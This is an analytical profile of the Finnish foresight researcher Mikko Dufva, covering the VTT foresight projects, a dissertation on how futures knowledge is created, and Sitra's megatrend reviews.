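# Mikko Dufva: foresight research at VTT and Aalto University, and work at Sitra

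## From engineering studies to foresight projects at VTT

Mikko Dufva is a Finnish foresight specialist who leads the foresight team at Sitra, the Finnish Innovation Fund. On the Sitra profile page *Mikko Dufva*, Dufva lists the team's work as megatrends (broad, long-term directions of change), weak signals (early, still minor signs of a change that may become important), foresight tools and "extending the power to define futures". Sitra has given the post's English title as both Lead Specialist and Senior Lead, Foresight and Training. Dufva is also a docent of futures studies at Aalto University. The title recognises competence to teach and research a field and is not a full-time post. According to Sitra, Dufva's teaching there includes scenario thinking and foresight methods.

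### Foresight and the Finnish institutions

Foresight is organised, usually participatory work that explores several possible futures in order to guide decisions in the present. Forecasting attempts to predict what will happen. Dufva's doctoral dissertation, *Knowledge creation in foresight* (2015), explains the difference with a story about the heads of manufacturing companies who worry about disruptions in their industry. Herman pays consultants for a forecast. They extrapolate trends, run simulations and advise investing in additive manufacturing (3D printing). Wendell uses foresight, gathering experts who look for weak signals, answer questionnaires and write four scenarios. But colleagues who took no part find the scenarios remote from their daily work, and the report ends up on a shelf.

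Public or publicly funded bodies do much of Finland's foresight work. VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland, where Dufva worked before Sitra, is a state-owned research and technology organisation that does applied research for companies and authorities. It had about 3,000 employees in the years described here. Sitra is a public fund that answers to the Finnish parliament. It does its own futures work and, through the national foresight network, brings together other organisations that do the same.

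Since the 1990s, the government has prepared a Report on the Future once in each parliamentary term. The report covers strategic questions some 10 to 20 years ahead and is submitted to parliament, which replies with a statement. The politicians who draft the next Government Programme use the report as one of their inputs. The 2013 report looked ahead to 2030 under the theme "Well-being through sustainable growth". Dufva studied it twice, first as a doctoral researcher and then for the Prime Minister's Office.

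### From water models to VTT

Dufva studied systems analysis and operations research for a master's degree in technology at Aalto. The field is roughly the mathematics of modelling complicated systems and choosing between courses of action. Dufva then worked at the Finnish Environment Institute. In the Aalto University career interview *Mikko Dufva*, Dufva describes that work as multi-criteria decision analysis and water restoration, which in practice meant interpreting models for people with a stake in the water sector. The published biographies don't give years for the degree or the job.

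Multi-criteria decision analysis is a way of comparing options when people care about several things that have no common unit. An invented case shows how it works. Suppose an authority can either hold a regulated lake high all summer or let its level vary more naturally. Analysts score each option from 0 to 100 on three criteria:

| | Recreation | Fish stocks | Flood protection |
|---|---|---|---|
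| High summer level | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Natural variation | 40 | 80 | 60 |

A cottage owner gives recreation a weight of 0.6 and the other criteria 0.2 each. The weighted totals are then 70 for the high level and 52 for natural variation. A fisher who gives fish stocks the 0.6 gets 46 and 68, so the ranking reverses even though both accept every score in the table. The calculation doesn't determine whose weights the authority should use, but it helps people see whether they disagree about how the lake behaves or about what they want from it. Somebody has to explain the model well enough for them to discuss this.

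Dufva recalled in the Aalto interview initially thinking, in a "rather straightforward, engineer-like way", that there were problems and then solutions to them. After starting work, Dufva discovered that people could define the same problem in many different ways.

Dufva was looking for new challenges and noticed that VTT's foresight team wanted a doctoral researcher. No source gives the exact date of the move to the team. Work on the dissertation began in January 2012. Dufva recalls that it started with a wavy line Toni Ahlqvist drew to show knowledge spreading out and drawing together again during a foresight process (a single, temporary exercise such as a series of workshops). Ahlqvist, a principal scientist at VTT with a background in economic geography and innovation studies, became Dufva's thesis advisor and most frequent co-author in these years. Ahlqvist had managed several roadmapping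 projects at VTT and left for the University of Oulu at the end of November 2015.

### Three projects, 2012–2013

#### Water in the Atacama

The project "Innovation capacity in Antofagasta" ran from January 2012 to December 2013 and was meant to help the region develop sustainably through innovation. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland funded it, and VTT carried it out with CICITEM, a mining research centre in northern Chile. Antofagasta depends on mining and, according to the OECD, is one of the most arid regions in the world. In *Research on progress*, a paper on CICITEM, VTT's Tatu Lyytinen judged that Chile had not organised its innovation system (the companies, research bodies and authorities whose interactions produce innovations) to make science and technology serve economic and social development.

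Dufva worked on the foresight part of the project with Totti Könnölä, of the Insight Foresight Institute in Madrid, and Raija Koivisto, a VTT researcher. In spring 2013 they ran "Water in Antofagasta 2040" with CICITEM's staff. The exercise was meant to create a shared vision of water issues, bring industry, government and researchers into closer contact, and enable CICITEM to run such exercises itself. They chose water partly because the local parties were in conflict over it, and hoped that looking almost thirty years ahead would make solutions easier to discuss.

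About 50 people came to a conference, and 42 of them answered a survey. Two workshops of around 20 people followed. In the second, the participants drew up four roadmaps, which are timelines of expected steps in technology, markets or policy, and the organisers made them state who would be responsible for each action. The mining companies largely stayed away, which Dufva, Könnölä and Koivisto attributed to past experiences and a lack of collaboration between sectors. The team interviewed five of them instead, but conceded that interviews could not replace a discussion between the companies and everyone else. The lack of that discussion is a real weakness in an exercise about conflicts over water.

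The participants' first ideas were mostly about mining. When pressed to think further ahead, they began to talk about "water scarcity as an asset" and new industries that would use the desert and the sun. One CICITEM researcher described learning to "bring ideas that were high up in the sky down to earth". Others at CICITEM had declined to take part. The team worried about creating an in-group of enthusiasts, so it asked the most involved researchers to win over their reluctant colleagues.

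It is hard to say how much changed afterwards, because the three authors relied on their own notes and a half-day evaluation with key participants, and they wrote that the final impacts would take longer to observe. CICITEM was by then planning another foresight project. Its *Innovation Capacity in Antofagasta Region Final Seminar Program* (2013), for the closing event on 14 October, lists CICITEM's own Luis Cisternas as presenter of the water exercise, a small sign that the centre had taken over the work.

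#### A foresight network inside VTT

In the same two years, VTT ran an internal project to spread foresight beyond the specialist team. Dufva helped design and facilitate the main activities: a training programme in spring 2013, an online platform, and four workshops called "foresight case clinics", each of which applied foresight to a problem in an ongoing project. The network grew to about 200 people, roughly 7% of the staff.

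The training exposed a misunderstanding. VTT's technology experts were curious, but they also wanted to know how the foresight team could claim to know the future. The team saw its job as helping the experts think through alternatives, not as claiming to know what would happen. It had also expected its colleagues to adopt its idea of foresight, but most of them only wanted to learn what they could use at work.

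The case clinics also did not go as planned. They were supposed to produce general tools for project work, but they mainly produced metaphors, such as "positive envy points" and "GMO theme parks", which Dufva and Ahlqvist admit may be cryptic to anyone who was not in the room. VTT staff did reuse the training materials in other projects. While the network was running, VTT's management published a new strategy that included foresight and innovation policy among its key perspectives. Dufva and Ahlqvist think the network was one influence on the strategy, but they could point to no formal link and had no systematic data on what colleagues thought of foresight before and after.

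#### A roadmap for South Australian forestry

VTT did the "South Australian Cellulosic Value Chain Technology Roadmap" as contract research in 2012 and 2013, with the state government of South Australia as the main client. It aimed to renew the forest industry of the Green Triangle, a region that had stuck with low technology and faced global competition. Dufva took part in the interviews and workshops and helped design the method.

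The team began with 23 company interviews. Sawmills, hauliers, forest owners and suppliers saw one another as the main competition, distrusted the government in Adelaide, and blamed their troubles on electricity prices, taxes and foreign owners. Dufva and Ahlqvist judged the industry to be 10 to 20 years behind the world's best technology. They described the region as locked in, because each firm behaved understandably but together the firms produced a result that none of them wanted. The interviewers therefore also showed people bioplastics and transparent films made from cellulose, and urged them to keep asking the government what it would do with the results.

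Experts in Finland then wrote four roadmaps, one each on wood as mass, as energy, as molecules and as atoms. Local seminars translated the roadmaps into regional terms. These seminars and meetings with the government led to recommendations, arranged in seven pathways for the short and medium term.

Of the three projects, this one left the clearest evidence of its influence. The South Australian Forest Industry Advisory Board based its 2014 blueprint for the industry on the results, and a further phase of a regional forestry programme offered more than 10 million Australian dollars for projects in line with the recommendations. Dufva and Ahlqvist, who make these connections, were describing their own project, but outsiders can check the published blueprint and the budget. The Chilean and internal VTT projects left no comparable evidence. Dufva later reanalysed all three projects as material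 for the dissertation's theory.

### The summer at IIASA

Dufva spent the summer of 2014 at IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, with funding from the Academy of Finland. Leena Ilmola-Sheppard, who publishes as Leena Ilmola, guided the work there, and the two designed a study of the 2013 Report on the Future. Dufva was not involved in making the report but could read what its makers had written while preparing it, including classified minutes of government meetings. The study traced how the participants' concepts shifted as they discussed the future. Dufva calls the stay a key event in developing the dissertation.

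### The 2015 study for the Prime Minister's Office

The Prime Minister's Office wanted to improve dialogue on the future between government and parliament, and on 30 November 2015 it published a Finnish-language report on the subject, *Miten edistää hallituksen ja eduskunnan välistä tulevaisuusdialogia?* ("How to promote dialogue on the future between government and parliament?"). Dufva and Ahlqvist (2015) began with the problems of the 2013 exercise, in which criticism of one part, a report led by the philosopher Pekka Himanen, had partly overshadowed the rest. The organisers had also collected citizens' views online but had not properly incorporated them into the result. Dufva and Ahlqvist thought that Finland had plenty of information about the future but had trouble getting this scattered information to decision-makers when they could use it.

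Dufva and Ahlqvist compared how fifteen countries and the European Union organised foresight, and sorted the arrangements into foresight units inside government, large separate projects, networks, and work bought from outside. Sweden's Commission on the Future held a broad, participatory inquiry for a year and a half, but critics said its final report lacked concrete measures. They concluded that planners should decide at the outset who will use the results and how. Britain moved its horizon scanning, the systematic search for signs of change, to the Cabinet Office so that it could work across ministries, but critics complained that the work was now closed to outsiders.

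Six metaphors for national foresight follow: an oracle, a machine, a garden, an open space, a power struggle and a maze. Each serves as both a description and a warning. The machine, for instance, gathers large amounts of data and sifts them for signals. Its output looks objective, but someone chose the sources, and averaging tends to discard unusual ideas as noise.

The paper's own proposal is a loop of four activities (monitoring, analysis, discussion and action) that run partly at the same time. One of its several examples is synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for chosen purposes. The process would start with an open discussion of what different groups hope for and fear, without seeking consensus. Alongside it, others would chart megatrends, such as automation and falling costs, and weak signals, such as bioterrorism or protests against gene technology. A smaller group would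 use the results to create images of the future, from which officials could plan research programmes. The paper also recommends an exit strategy for any technology the state backs, citing the Talvivaara mine in Finland, where a supposedly clean method of extracting metal with microbes ended in environmental failure and cost taxpayers money.

For the Report on the Future itself they set out four options:

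1. Keep the existing process, with better participation and more expertise in methods.
2. Treat the report as a continuously updated view, which draws on many smaller foresight projects and on discussions throughout the term.
3. Use the report to provoke debate about alternative futures.
4. Hand the writing to scientists, on the model of the UN climate panel.

They recommended the second option, with the first as their next choice. Of the two more radical options, they preferred the third. They warned that the second option would produce separate projects with no overall view if officials did not adopt systemic thinking. One argument for the recommendation was that Finnish practice was already moving that way, since the government had appointed a group to coordinate national foresight in January 2015. The foreign cases are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose them for interest and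 applicability and had already argued for systemic foresight in their own articles. The study is best read as a reasoned proposal, and it does not test whether continuous foresight leads to better decisions.

Dufva defended the dissertation on 22 January 2016 and stayed at VTT for some time before moving to Sitra as a leading specialist in foresight. In the interview with Aalto University, Dufva names synthetic biology and the future of work among the themes of the VTT years, but does not date them.

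## The doctoral dissertation on how knowledge about the future is created

Dufva wrote the dissertation for the Department of Mathematics and Systems Analysis at Aalto University's School of Science. Ahti Salo, a professor there, supervised it, and Ahlqvist was the advisor. The opponent at the public defence was Matthias Weber of the Austrian Institute of Technology, and one of the two preliminary examiners was Per Dannemand Andersen of the Technical University of Denmark. Both had published on foresight as a system, and Dufva builds on their work.

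The thesis consists of a summary and four articles, and Dufva was lead author of all four. Three came out in journals in 2015, and the fourth was still a submitted manuscript. Ahlqvist co-wrote three of the four and proposed the first article's method and case. Könnölä and Koivisto co-wrote the article on Antofagasta, and Ilmola helped design the study of the Report on the Future. The material comes from five foresight projects: the three that VTT ran in Chile, South Australia and its own organisation, a roadmap for building services that VTT began in 2006, and the government's 2013 report.

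### Experts in, knowledge out

Dufva's main question is how people create futures knowledge in foresight. In the lecture that opened the defence, Dufva objected that the usual answer leaves the creation of knowledge "a black box". In that answer, organisers gather insightful experts and apply methods systematically, and "out comes futures knowledge" in documents that advise decision-makers. The remedy for a poor result is to invite more people. This account also leaves out the ideas that never reach the final document, and explains little about whose image of the future the document presents.

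In the story of the manufacturing heads, Herman has his forecast and Wendell has his scenarios. A third character, Russell, encourages people throughout the company to start their own discussions of the future, invites outsiders to challenge them, and asks everyone to explain their reasoning. From the outside it looks like a mess. When the friends meet again, Russell has no slides or scenarios to show, but understands the narrow conditions under which Herman's predictions make sense and what Wendell's scenarios left out.

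Dufva defines futures knowledge as perceptions about futures, expressed in documents, discussions or actions. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but a statement about an open future is not yet true or false. Dufva and Ahlqvist therefore suggest "justified contingent plausibilities", which are images of the future that people can defend under stated assumptions and that depend on what people do now. Two contradictory scenarios can both qualify. The definition suits workshops, where nobody can check the answers. But it also means that the theory explains how people come to share a view of the future without providing a way to judge whether that view is any good.

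### Four types of knowledge and six conversions

Dufva sorts futures knowledge into four types.

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Codified | Knowledge in documents or databases that people outside the process can use |
| Articulated | What participants express during the process, in terms that depend on the setting |
| Embodied | The skills, expertise and experience that people carry with them |
| Out-of-radar | Ideas that seem irrelevant or out of scope at first but can open a new direction |

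Dufva and Ahlqvist started from a well-known model by the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, in which an organisation creates knowledge by repeatedly turning tacit know-how into explicit statements and back. Critics had called that model mechanical. Dufva and Ahlqvist dropped the fixed cycle and distinguished what people say in a room from what they write for outsiders. This distinction matters because the metaphors from VTT's case clinics, for example, meant something to the participants but little to anyone else.

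Six conversions connect the types:

1. **Reflecting** (out-of-radar to embodied): a participant tests a strange idea against what they already know.
2. **Sharing and articulating** (embodied to articulated): a participant puts expertise into words that the others can follow.
3. **Abstracting and synthesising** (articulated to codified): the group turns its discussion into something outsiders can read.
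4. **Connecting and interpreting** (codified to articulated): someone brings a report into the discussion and explains what it means there.
5. **Learning** (articulated to embodied): what people hear changes how they think.
6. **Broadening and associating** (embodied to out-of-radar): having changed their thinking, people notice possibilities they would have dismissed before.

In this scheme, knowledge in a document isn't converted directly into a person's thinking. Somebody has to interpret the document in a discussion first, which would explain why Wendell's scenarios went unused. But the scheme has no obvious place for someone who learns from a report by reading it alone.

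Out-of-radar knowledge also fits poorly with the other types. The terms codified, articulated and embodied describe whether knowledge is in a document, a conversation or a person, while out-of-radar describes what an idea does to a discussion. Dufva writes that out-of-radar knowledge appears as a process rather than as separate utterances. This makes it hard to identify, as the first article found.

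### The 2006 workshop, phrase by phrase

On 15 June 2006, 18 VTT researchers spent five hours discussing the future of building services such as heating, ventilation and automation. For the last task they split into two groups, each of which filled in a table of emerging technologies. VTT had recorded and transcribed these discussions. Dufva, who had not taken part, analysed them in 2013.

The transcripts contained 466 phrases from the first group and 359 from the second, counting each statement, comment or question as a phrase. Dufva and Ahlqvist gave each phrase two codes. The first recorded whether the phrase opened a topic, elaborated on it, closed it or did none of these. They counted an opening as +1 and a closing as −1, and plotted the running total to see when the discussion widened and narrowed. The second code recorded the source of the knowledge, such as a report, professional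 competence, a past project or an opinion. Three of the source codes stood for out-of-radar knowledge: reframing a topic, challenging an assumption, and building on earlier remarks to reach something new.

Most phrases expressed what the participants already knew from their work. They reframed the discussion in 8 places and challenged assumptions in 12. In one exchange, the first group was discussing how to read district heating and water meters remotely and at the same time. Someone brought up information systems for whole buildings, and another participant objected that residents care about their own apartment. A third concluded that the topic was really apartment information systems, and someone then suggested naming an "energy saver of the month". The reframing makes sense only in light of the remarks before it.

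The second group's example began with a challenge from one participant, who imagined a house that supplied all its own energy and water. Others compared it with the closed water cycle of a paper mill and mentioned scarce resources, and then someone proposed that buildings could produce all energy. Within three more remarks the group had the phrase "energy-producing buildings". A participant then recalled that a vision for 2030 already mentioned them. So the idea was new to the conversation but not to the field, and the method can't distinguish between these two kinds of novelty.

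Dufva and Ahlqvist concluded that new ideas usually come from exchanges between participants rather than from one visionary. Their examples fit this well, but the conclusion partly follows from the coding scheme, which counts building on others' remarks as a sign of out-of-radar knowledge. The coding also depends on one analyst's interpretation, and Dufva and Ahlqvist suggest having several researchers code a transcript independently.

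Dufva and Ahlqvist also compared the groups, and cautiously suggest that facilitation helps. A foresight expert led the second group firmly, summing up each topic before moving on, and this group produced more out-of-radar phrases despite talking less. But the first group had more reframings (6 against 2) and more challenges to assumptions (7 against 5), so the second group's lead presumably came from remarks that built on earlier ones. A facilitator who keeps people on one topic would encourage such remarks. With only two groups, the difference could also have come from who was in them.

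### Foresight as a system

A workshop lasts a day, but its participants bring views from earlier projects and leave with new ones. Dufva therefore distinguishes a foresight process from a foresight system, which is the lasting but changing set of people and organisations whose interaction connects separate processes. No one controls the system or sees all of it. Dufva describes it using six elements, and most of the examples here come from the South Australian forestry project.

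| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | People, groups or organisations that can act | Sawmills, hauliers, the state government, Finnish experts |
| Cognitive schemes | Agents' assumptions about one another and their surroundings | The belief that local firms are the main competitors |
| Strategic objects | Focal points that someone builds to bring agents together | The view of wood as mass, energy, molecules and atoms |
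| Mediating events | Occasions for contact or exchange | Company interviews and local seminars |
| Memory objects | Results packaged for later use | Roadmaps and recommendations |
| Metaphors | Images that help people think about an issue | "GMO theme parks", from VTT's internal network |

The same object can have more than one role. The forestry roadmaps were memory objects when the experts finished them in Finland, and became strategic objects when local people gathered to discuss them.

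The elements belong to a loop of three parts: process knowledge, capabilities and relations. Process knowledge is what people produce or share during the exercise, including memory objects and metaphors. Suppose a sawmill manager reads a roadmap and becomes convinced that the region could make bioplastics. The manager's assumptions have changed, and with them the manager's capabilities. A neighbouring firm may now look like a possible partner, which changes their relations, and the two may develop an idea neither would have had alone. That idea is new process knowledge, which starts the loop again. Organisers can't directly change what people assume, but they can choose the topic and the occasion, so Dufva and Ahlqvist regard strategic objects and mediating events as the main ways to influence a foresight system.

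The loop is a plausible account of the VTT projects, but the thesis doesn't measure its steps. That would require recording people's assumptions before and after an exercise and then following their contacts. Dufva acknowledges that the six elements describe a system at one point in time and don't directly show why it changed.

#### Four layers

The article on Antofagasta adds a way to sort the effects of an exercise. It distinguishes four layers:

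- **Landscape:** outside developments that the participants can hardly influence, such as changes in the world economy.
- **Innovation system:** how companies, research bodies and authorities work together.
- **Organisation:** an organisation's strategy, culture and use of resources.
- **Individual:** a person's skills and ways of thinking.

Dufva, Könnölä and Koivisto combine these layers with knowledge, capabilities and relations, which gives a grid of twelve cells. In Antofagasta, the changes in relations included people from different sectors meeting for the first time, at the innovation system layer, and better contacts and status for CICITEM, at the organisation layer. The changes in capabilities included individual researchers learning to run a foresight exercise.

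The grid is useful as a checklist, especially for the individual layer, which the three authors think foresight research neglects. It is weaker as evidence of success, because the team used the same framework to structure its half-day evaluation and so was likely to find something for every cell. A filled cell may also overstate how deeply participants learned. The article cites a study by Schartinger and colleagues (2012) in which participants gained new perspectives from a foresight process but did not change their lines of thinking.

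### Futures knowledge as a network

The last part of the theory treats futures knowledge as a network of the concepts people use when they talk about the future. Two concepts are linked when people discuss them together. A technology expert and a politician may consider different parts of the same network important. The network changes when people emphasise different concepts, make or drop links between them, or, less often, introduce a new concept. The forestry project, for example, introduced nanocellulose and bio-based polymers into discussions of the Green Triangle's future.

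In Antofagasta, the participants at first linked water scarcity mainly to mining and saw it as a barrier. During an intensive workshop session, they began to see it as a research opportunity and a selling point. A dry region has good reason to study how mines can manage with less water, and could offer what it learns to others. Scarcity, mining and research were all familiar ideas, but the participants connected them in a new way and so could discuss a different future for the region.

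An invented count shows how an analyst might trace such a change. Imagine ten passages about scarcity in the notes from the start of a project, and ten more in the notes from the end:

| | Passages on scarcity | Also mention mining | Also mention research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| End | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The emphasis on scarcity is the same, but scarcity is now linked most strongly to research rather than mining. The count doesn't show whether people think scarcity hinders research or attracts it, so someone still has to read the passages.

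Dufva, Ilmola and Ahlqvist used this kind of text mining on documents from the making of the government's Report on the Future. They calculated which words occurred together, drew the results as concept maps and compared the maps from different phases of the work. They did this before reading the documents more closely, to limit the influence of their own expectations. They found that shared perceptions formed gradually from existing perceptions, and that new ones often joined the old ones instead of replacing them.

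This agrees with the workshop study at a much larger scale and with quite different material, which makes the agreement more interesting. Still, documents show only what people were willing to write down. An editor may cut a concept from a draft even though everyone involved still thinks about it.

### The advice, and how far the evidence supports it

If foresight is a continuing system, one large project every few years is a poor way to organise it, so Dufva recommends many flexible processes that build on one another. They can be large or small, but they should leave people time to depart from the agenda, because a narrow brief and a tight schedule keep out unexpected ideas. The main product should be a changed discussion, with documents recording where it stood at particular times.

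Dufva considers the diversity of participants more important than their number. A small group with varied backgrounds may find new connections faster than a large one. A broad exercise that insists on consensus can end with an average view without the radical ideas, and a panel of similar experts will probably strengthen the view that already dominates. Worse, an organiser may have chosen a future in advance and use participation to persuade everyone else. Dufva therefore wants people to ask who decided what went into the final document, and to discuss assumptions that usually go unquestioned in national foresight, such as constant economic growth and the meaning of jobs.

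Much of this is sensible, and following the advice about who writes the final version would improve many foresight exercises whether or not the theory is right. But the thesis never compares a series of small processes with one large project, or a diverse group with one that is large but not diverse. To support small-scale experiments, Dufva cites Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), who argue for trying many projects and then committing money to the few that look best. They studied the funding of breakthrough technologies, so their work supports his advice only by analogy.

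The five cases also have limits. Dufva helped run three of the projects, and so had access to conversations an outsider would have missed, but also had a stake in how the projects turned out. The thesis leaves out the evaluation of foresight's impact, as Dufva acknowledges. Its method, grounded theory, builds concepts from the material instead of testing a theory fixed in advance. Dufva adjusted the models to fit the cases better, so the good fit can't count as a test of the models.

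Dufva anticipates the objection that case studies are a weak basis for generalisation. Dufva accepts that "there can always be more case studies" but argues that the range of these five gives a good general snapshot of foresight, at least as practised in Finland, which Dufva counts among the forerunners in policy-oriented foresight. Dufva adds that settings other than innovation systems may have features the theory misses. This is a fair defence of a limited claim. The projects range from a single workshop to a national report and cover three countries. However, VTT ran four of the five, including both projects abroad, so they vary more in setting than in who did the foresight.

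Dufva suggested following a foresight system over several projects, and studying a single organisation closely to see how people develop the ability to use futures knowledge. *Creating organisational futures knowledge in Finnish companies* (Niinisalo, Dufva and Pouru, 2018) later extended the research beyond VTT's projects and government foresight to businesses. It combined conceptual work with data from companies to examine how organisations create knowledge about futures and how they could do it better.

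## Work at Sitra: megatrend reviews, public roles and statements on AI

The published biographies don't date Dufva's move from VTT to Sitra. In a 2020 interview with Aalto University, Dufva recalled working on Sitra's *Megatrends 2020* report throughout the previous year, so Dufva had probably joined Sitra by the start of 2019.

The date Dufva became head of the foresight team is also missing. Dufva's *Megatrendit 2020* (2020) gives the author's post as *johtava asiantuntija*, or leading specialist. The same Finnish title appears beside Dufva's name in *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), a report by Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future. "Lead Specialist" and "Senior Lead" on Sitra's English pages therefore seem to be two translations of one title, not steps in a promotion. The duties did change, though. An earlier Sitra profile says Dufva studied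 trends, the tensions between them and people's images of the future, and doesn't mention leading a team.

### How a megatrend review works

Sitra has published trend lists since 2011 and fuller reviews since 2016. The reviews interpret global changes from Finland's point of view. Dufva wrote the 2020 edition alone, with advice from a small group of colleagues that included Katri Vataja, then head of foresight and strategy, and Veera Heinonen, who now directs foresight and training.

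Megatrends are changes already under way that will very probably continue, so they are not supposed to be surprising. Dufva compares them to the characters in a play. The audience knows from the programme who will appear, so the interesting part is what happens between them.

The work began in spring and summer 2019, when Dufva drew a first set of themes from about twenty recent trend reports. A checklist of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and cultural changes helped avoid gaps. Another tool, the three horizons model, separates today's pressures, the new practices that will compete with old ones in the near future, and the systemic changes further off. Sitra's staff discussed the themes in workshops, and an open survey asked for three changes, three uncertainties and three tensions. According to Dufva, the 144 answers confirmed the choice of themes and influenced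 their wording and emphasis. This was a fairly weak test, since people who answer a Sitra survey about the future may well know Sitra's earlier lists.

Dufva settled on five megatrends:

- Ecological reconstruction is urgent.
- The population is ageing and becoming more diverse.
- The power of networks is growing.
- Technology is becoming embedded in everything.
- The economic system is looking for a direction.

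Ecological reconstruction is the Finnish research unit BIOS's term for rethinking how a society produces energy, builds, and transports people and goods. Dufva treated it as the central megatrend and asked how each of the other four affects it.

#### Tensions

A tension is a point where developments conflict and the outcome is still open. Dufva's overview names a tension for eight of the ten possible pairs of its five megatrends. One is whether technology helps or hinders ecological reconstruction. Smart grids can even out peaks in electricity use, and AI can make energy use more efficient. But Dufva also cites researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who estimated that training a single AI algorithm could take as much as 600 megawatt-hours.

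The method has three possible results, which Dufva takes from an approach called future-oriented dialectics. His reference list includes Ahlqvist's 2018 study of dialectical futures research. In absorption, one development is much stronger and pulls the other along. In synthesis, a new direction resolves the tension. In a parallax gap, both developments continue side by side and form a contradictory whole. Dufva doesn't work through the energy example, but absorption might mean that computing keeps growing and climate policy has to adjust to it. A synthesis might be data centres that do their heaviest work when there is plenty of wind power. In a parallax gap, the grid would become more efficient while AI used up the energy saved.

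Almost any result would fit one of these descriptions, and the method has no step for estimating which is most likely. It is useful for stopping people from treating a trend as inevitable. Dufva also argues that the existence of tensions shows that people can influence the future. That conclusion is hasty, because a Finnish town council has very little say in the contest between China and the United States over AI, even though its outcome is also open.

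### What changed between editions

Sitra's *Megatrends 2026* (2026), the web page for the latest review, describes the earlier editions as well.

| Edition | Main themes | How the edition approaches them |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ecological sustainability, rapid technological development, geopolitical uncertainty | First comprehensive overview |
| 2017 | Work and livelihoods, democracy and participation, growth and progress | Significance for the Nordic model, in Finland's centenary year |
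| 2020 | Ecological reconstruction, population, networked power, technology, the economy | Tensions between megatrends |
| 2023 | Nature's carrying capacity, wellbeing, democracy, digital power, the economy | The futures triangle |
| 2026 | People and culture, power and politics, nature and resources, technology and the economy | Limits, changes and opportunities |

The futures triangle compares the weight of the past, the pressure of changes already under way and the pull of imagined futures. It covers what holds change back more fully than the 2020 method did. In the press release *Megatrends 2023*, Sitra (2023) said that Russia's war of aggression and the pandemic had narrowed and shortened people's view of the future.

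The 2026 edition covers the past ten years and the next ten. For each theme, it describes the limits within which people will build the future, what has changed and what opportunities there are. Sitra also added wild cards, unexpected developments that could drastically alter the direction of change. Dufva wrote this edition with Elina Kiiski-Kataja and Jenna Lähdemäki-Pekkinen, both foresight specialists at Sitra. In the 2 January press release (Sitra, 2026), Lähdemäki-Pekkinen comments on ageing and the environment, Kiiski-Kataja on democracy and Dufva on technology. This may reflect how they divided the work, but the summary credits all three with the whole edition.

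They conclude that Finland needs a new social contract, which Kiiski-Kataja defines as an agreement on how society shares power, responsibilities and rights. Dufva suggests basing it on a renewed democracy, a reformed welfare state and a forward-looking model for immigration, among other things.

The changes from one edition to the next reflect interpretation as much as changes in the world. Ageing is a main heading in 2020, loses that heading in 2023 and returns with special emphasis in 2026, although Finland's population kept ageing throughout. Dufva acknowledged this in 2020, writing that the megatrends had hardly changed since 2017 but that the update was worthwhile because some issues had become more pressing.

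It is sometimes hard to tell whether a review describes a change or recommends it. One trend in the 2020 edition is the growing importance of the circular economy, in which materials stay in use instead of becoming waste. Sitra also campaigns for the circular economy, and the edition's sources include Sitra's own roadmap for Finland. Dufva in effect answers that the review is not meant to cover everything and that its themes are chosen to advance discussion of alternative and desirable futures. That aim is reasonable, but a company that uses the list to plan investments should know about it.

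In the Aalto University interview, Dufva expected ecological reconstruction to "start rapidly" and Finnish energy, food production and work to change significantly over ten years. By January 2026, Sitra reported that other crises had drawn attention away from the environmental crisis, which was accelerating. The rapid start did not happen, though the ten years are not yet over.

#### Who uses the reviews

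Each edition comes with material for people who won't read a long report. Sitra's *Megatrendikortit 2023* (2023) is a pack of trend cards with instructions, which state that the cards can't predict the future. Users can, for example, pick a card and consider its effects over 5, 10 or 20 years, or draw three to six cards and rank them by importance to their organisation. Sitra's *Megatrend cards 2026* (2026) adds the wild cards.

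In the 2020 review, Dufva quotes an evaluation of Sitra's work, which found that a fairly wide range of organisations used the megatrends in strategy and planning. It also judged that Sitra had concentrated on the right things. Dufva chose the quotation, so it doesn't show whether the evaluators also had complaints. More recently, City of Espoo's *Sitra's Megatrends 2026* (2026) presented the latest review to local entrepreneurs. These examples are good evidence of the megatrends' reach, but they don't show whether the megatrend cards helped anyone make a better decision, which is much harder to find out.

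### Weak signals and power over the future

Megatrends direct attention to what most people already know, and weak signals are meant to correct for that. In the three horizons model, weak signals are present-day signs of a more distant future. Their role is much the same as that of out-of-radar knowledge in the dissertation, since both can take a discussion in a direction it wouldn't otherwise have taken.

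In an interview with the Finnish engineering company Valmet, *Open your mind to the future* (December 2024), Dufva explained that people can use weak signals by turning them into "what if?" questions, such as what if there were no electricity, or what if workplaces became somewhere people went to feel better. The electricity question tests how well prepared an organisation is, while the workplace question is a way to look for opportunities.

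In the same interview, Dufva described foresight as "three plus one steps":

1. Understand what is changing and form an overall picture.
2. Identify and challenge assumptions about those changes.
3. Imagine alternative futures.

The "plus one" is to use the results in decisions. Dufva warned that organisations that don't question their assumptions will "always end up doing the same things". The second step may well be the hardest for a company whose income comes from one kind of machine, because it could have to question whether customers will keep needing that machine.

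Dufva also told Valmet that research shows companies that practise foresight grow better and are more profitable. The interview includes no citation for this. Even if the pattern holds, it may be because profitable companies can more easily afford foresight.

The steps don't specify whose alternatives count. Dufva uses the Finnish word *tulevaisuusvalta*, "power over the future", for the power to define what the future might look like and who has a place in it. In the 2020 review, this appears as the tension between technology and networked power, which includes who decides about new technology and who owns the data that people produce every day. Dufva observed that legislation was lagging behind, and that actors had so far used data more for power and abuse, for example in elections, than for the common benefit. The review's example of an alternative is IHAN, a project in which individuals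 would decide which services could use their data and on what terms.

Sitra responds to the wider problem with a workshop method called Futures Frequency. Participants challenge existing assumptions about the future, imagine one they would prefer and plan action towards it. The materials include a facilitator's handbook with speaking points, so a teacher or a local association can run the workshop without a foresight specialist. The method is consistent with the dissertation's warning about organisers who choose a future in advance. But when schools, companies and officials all begin from the same list of megatrends, Sitra has a good deal of power over the future. Sitra acknowledges part of this problem by describing the list as a well-grounded interpretation, not a single truth.

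### Teaching, talks and evidence to parliament

Dufva's docentship at Aalto has no published starting date. Dufva's *What are the key tensions influencing our futures?*, a set of slides for a 2021 course there, covers the five megatrends of 2020 and ends with Futures Frequency. It lists open questions for each megatrend, such as "Who gets to decide on technology?"

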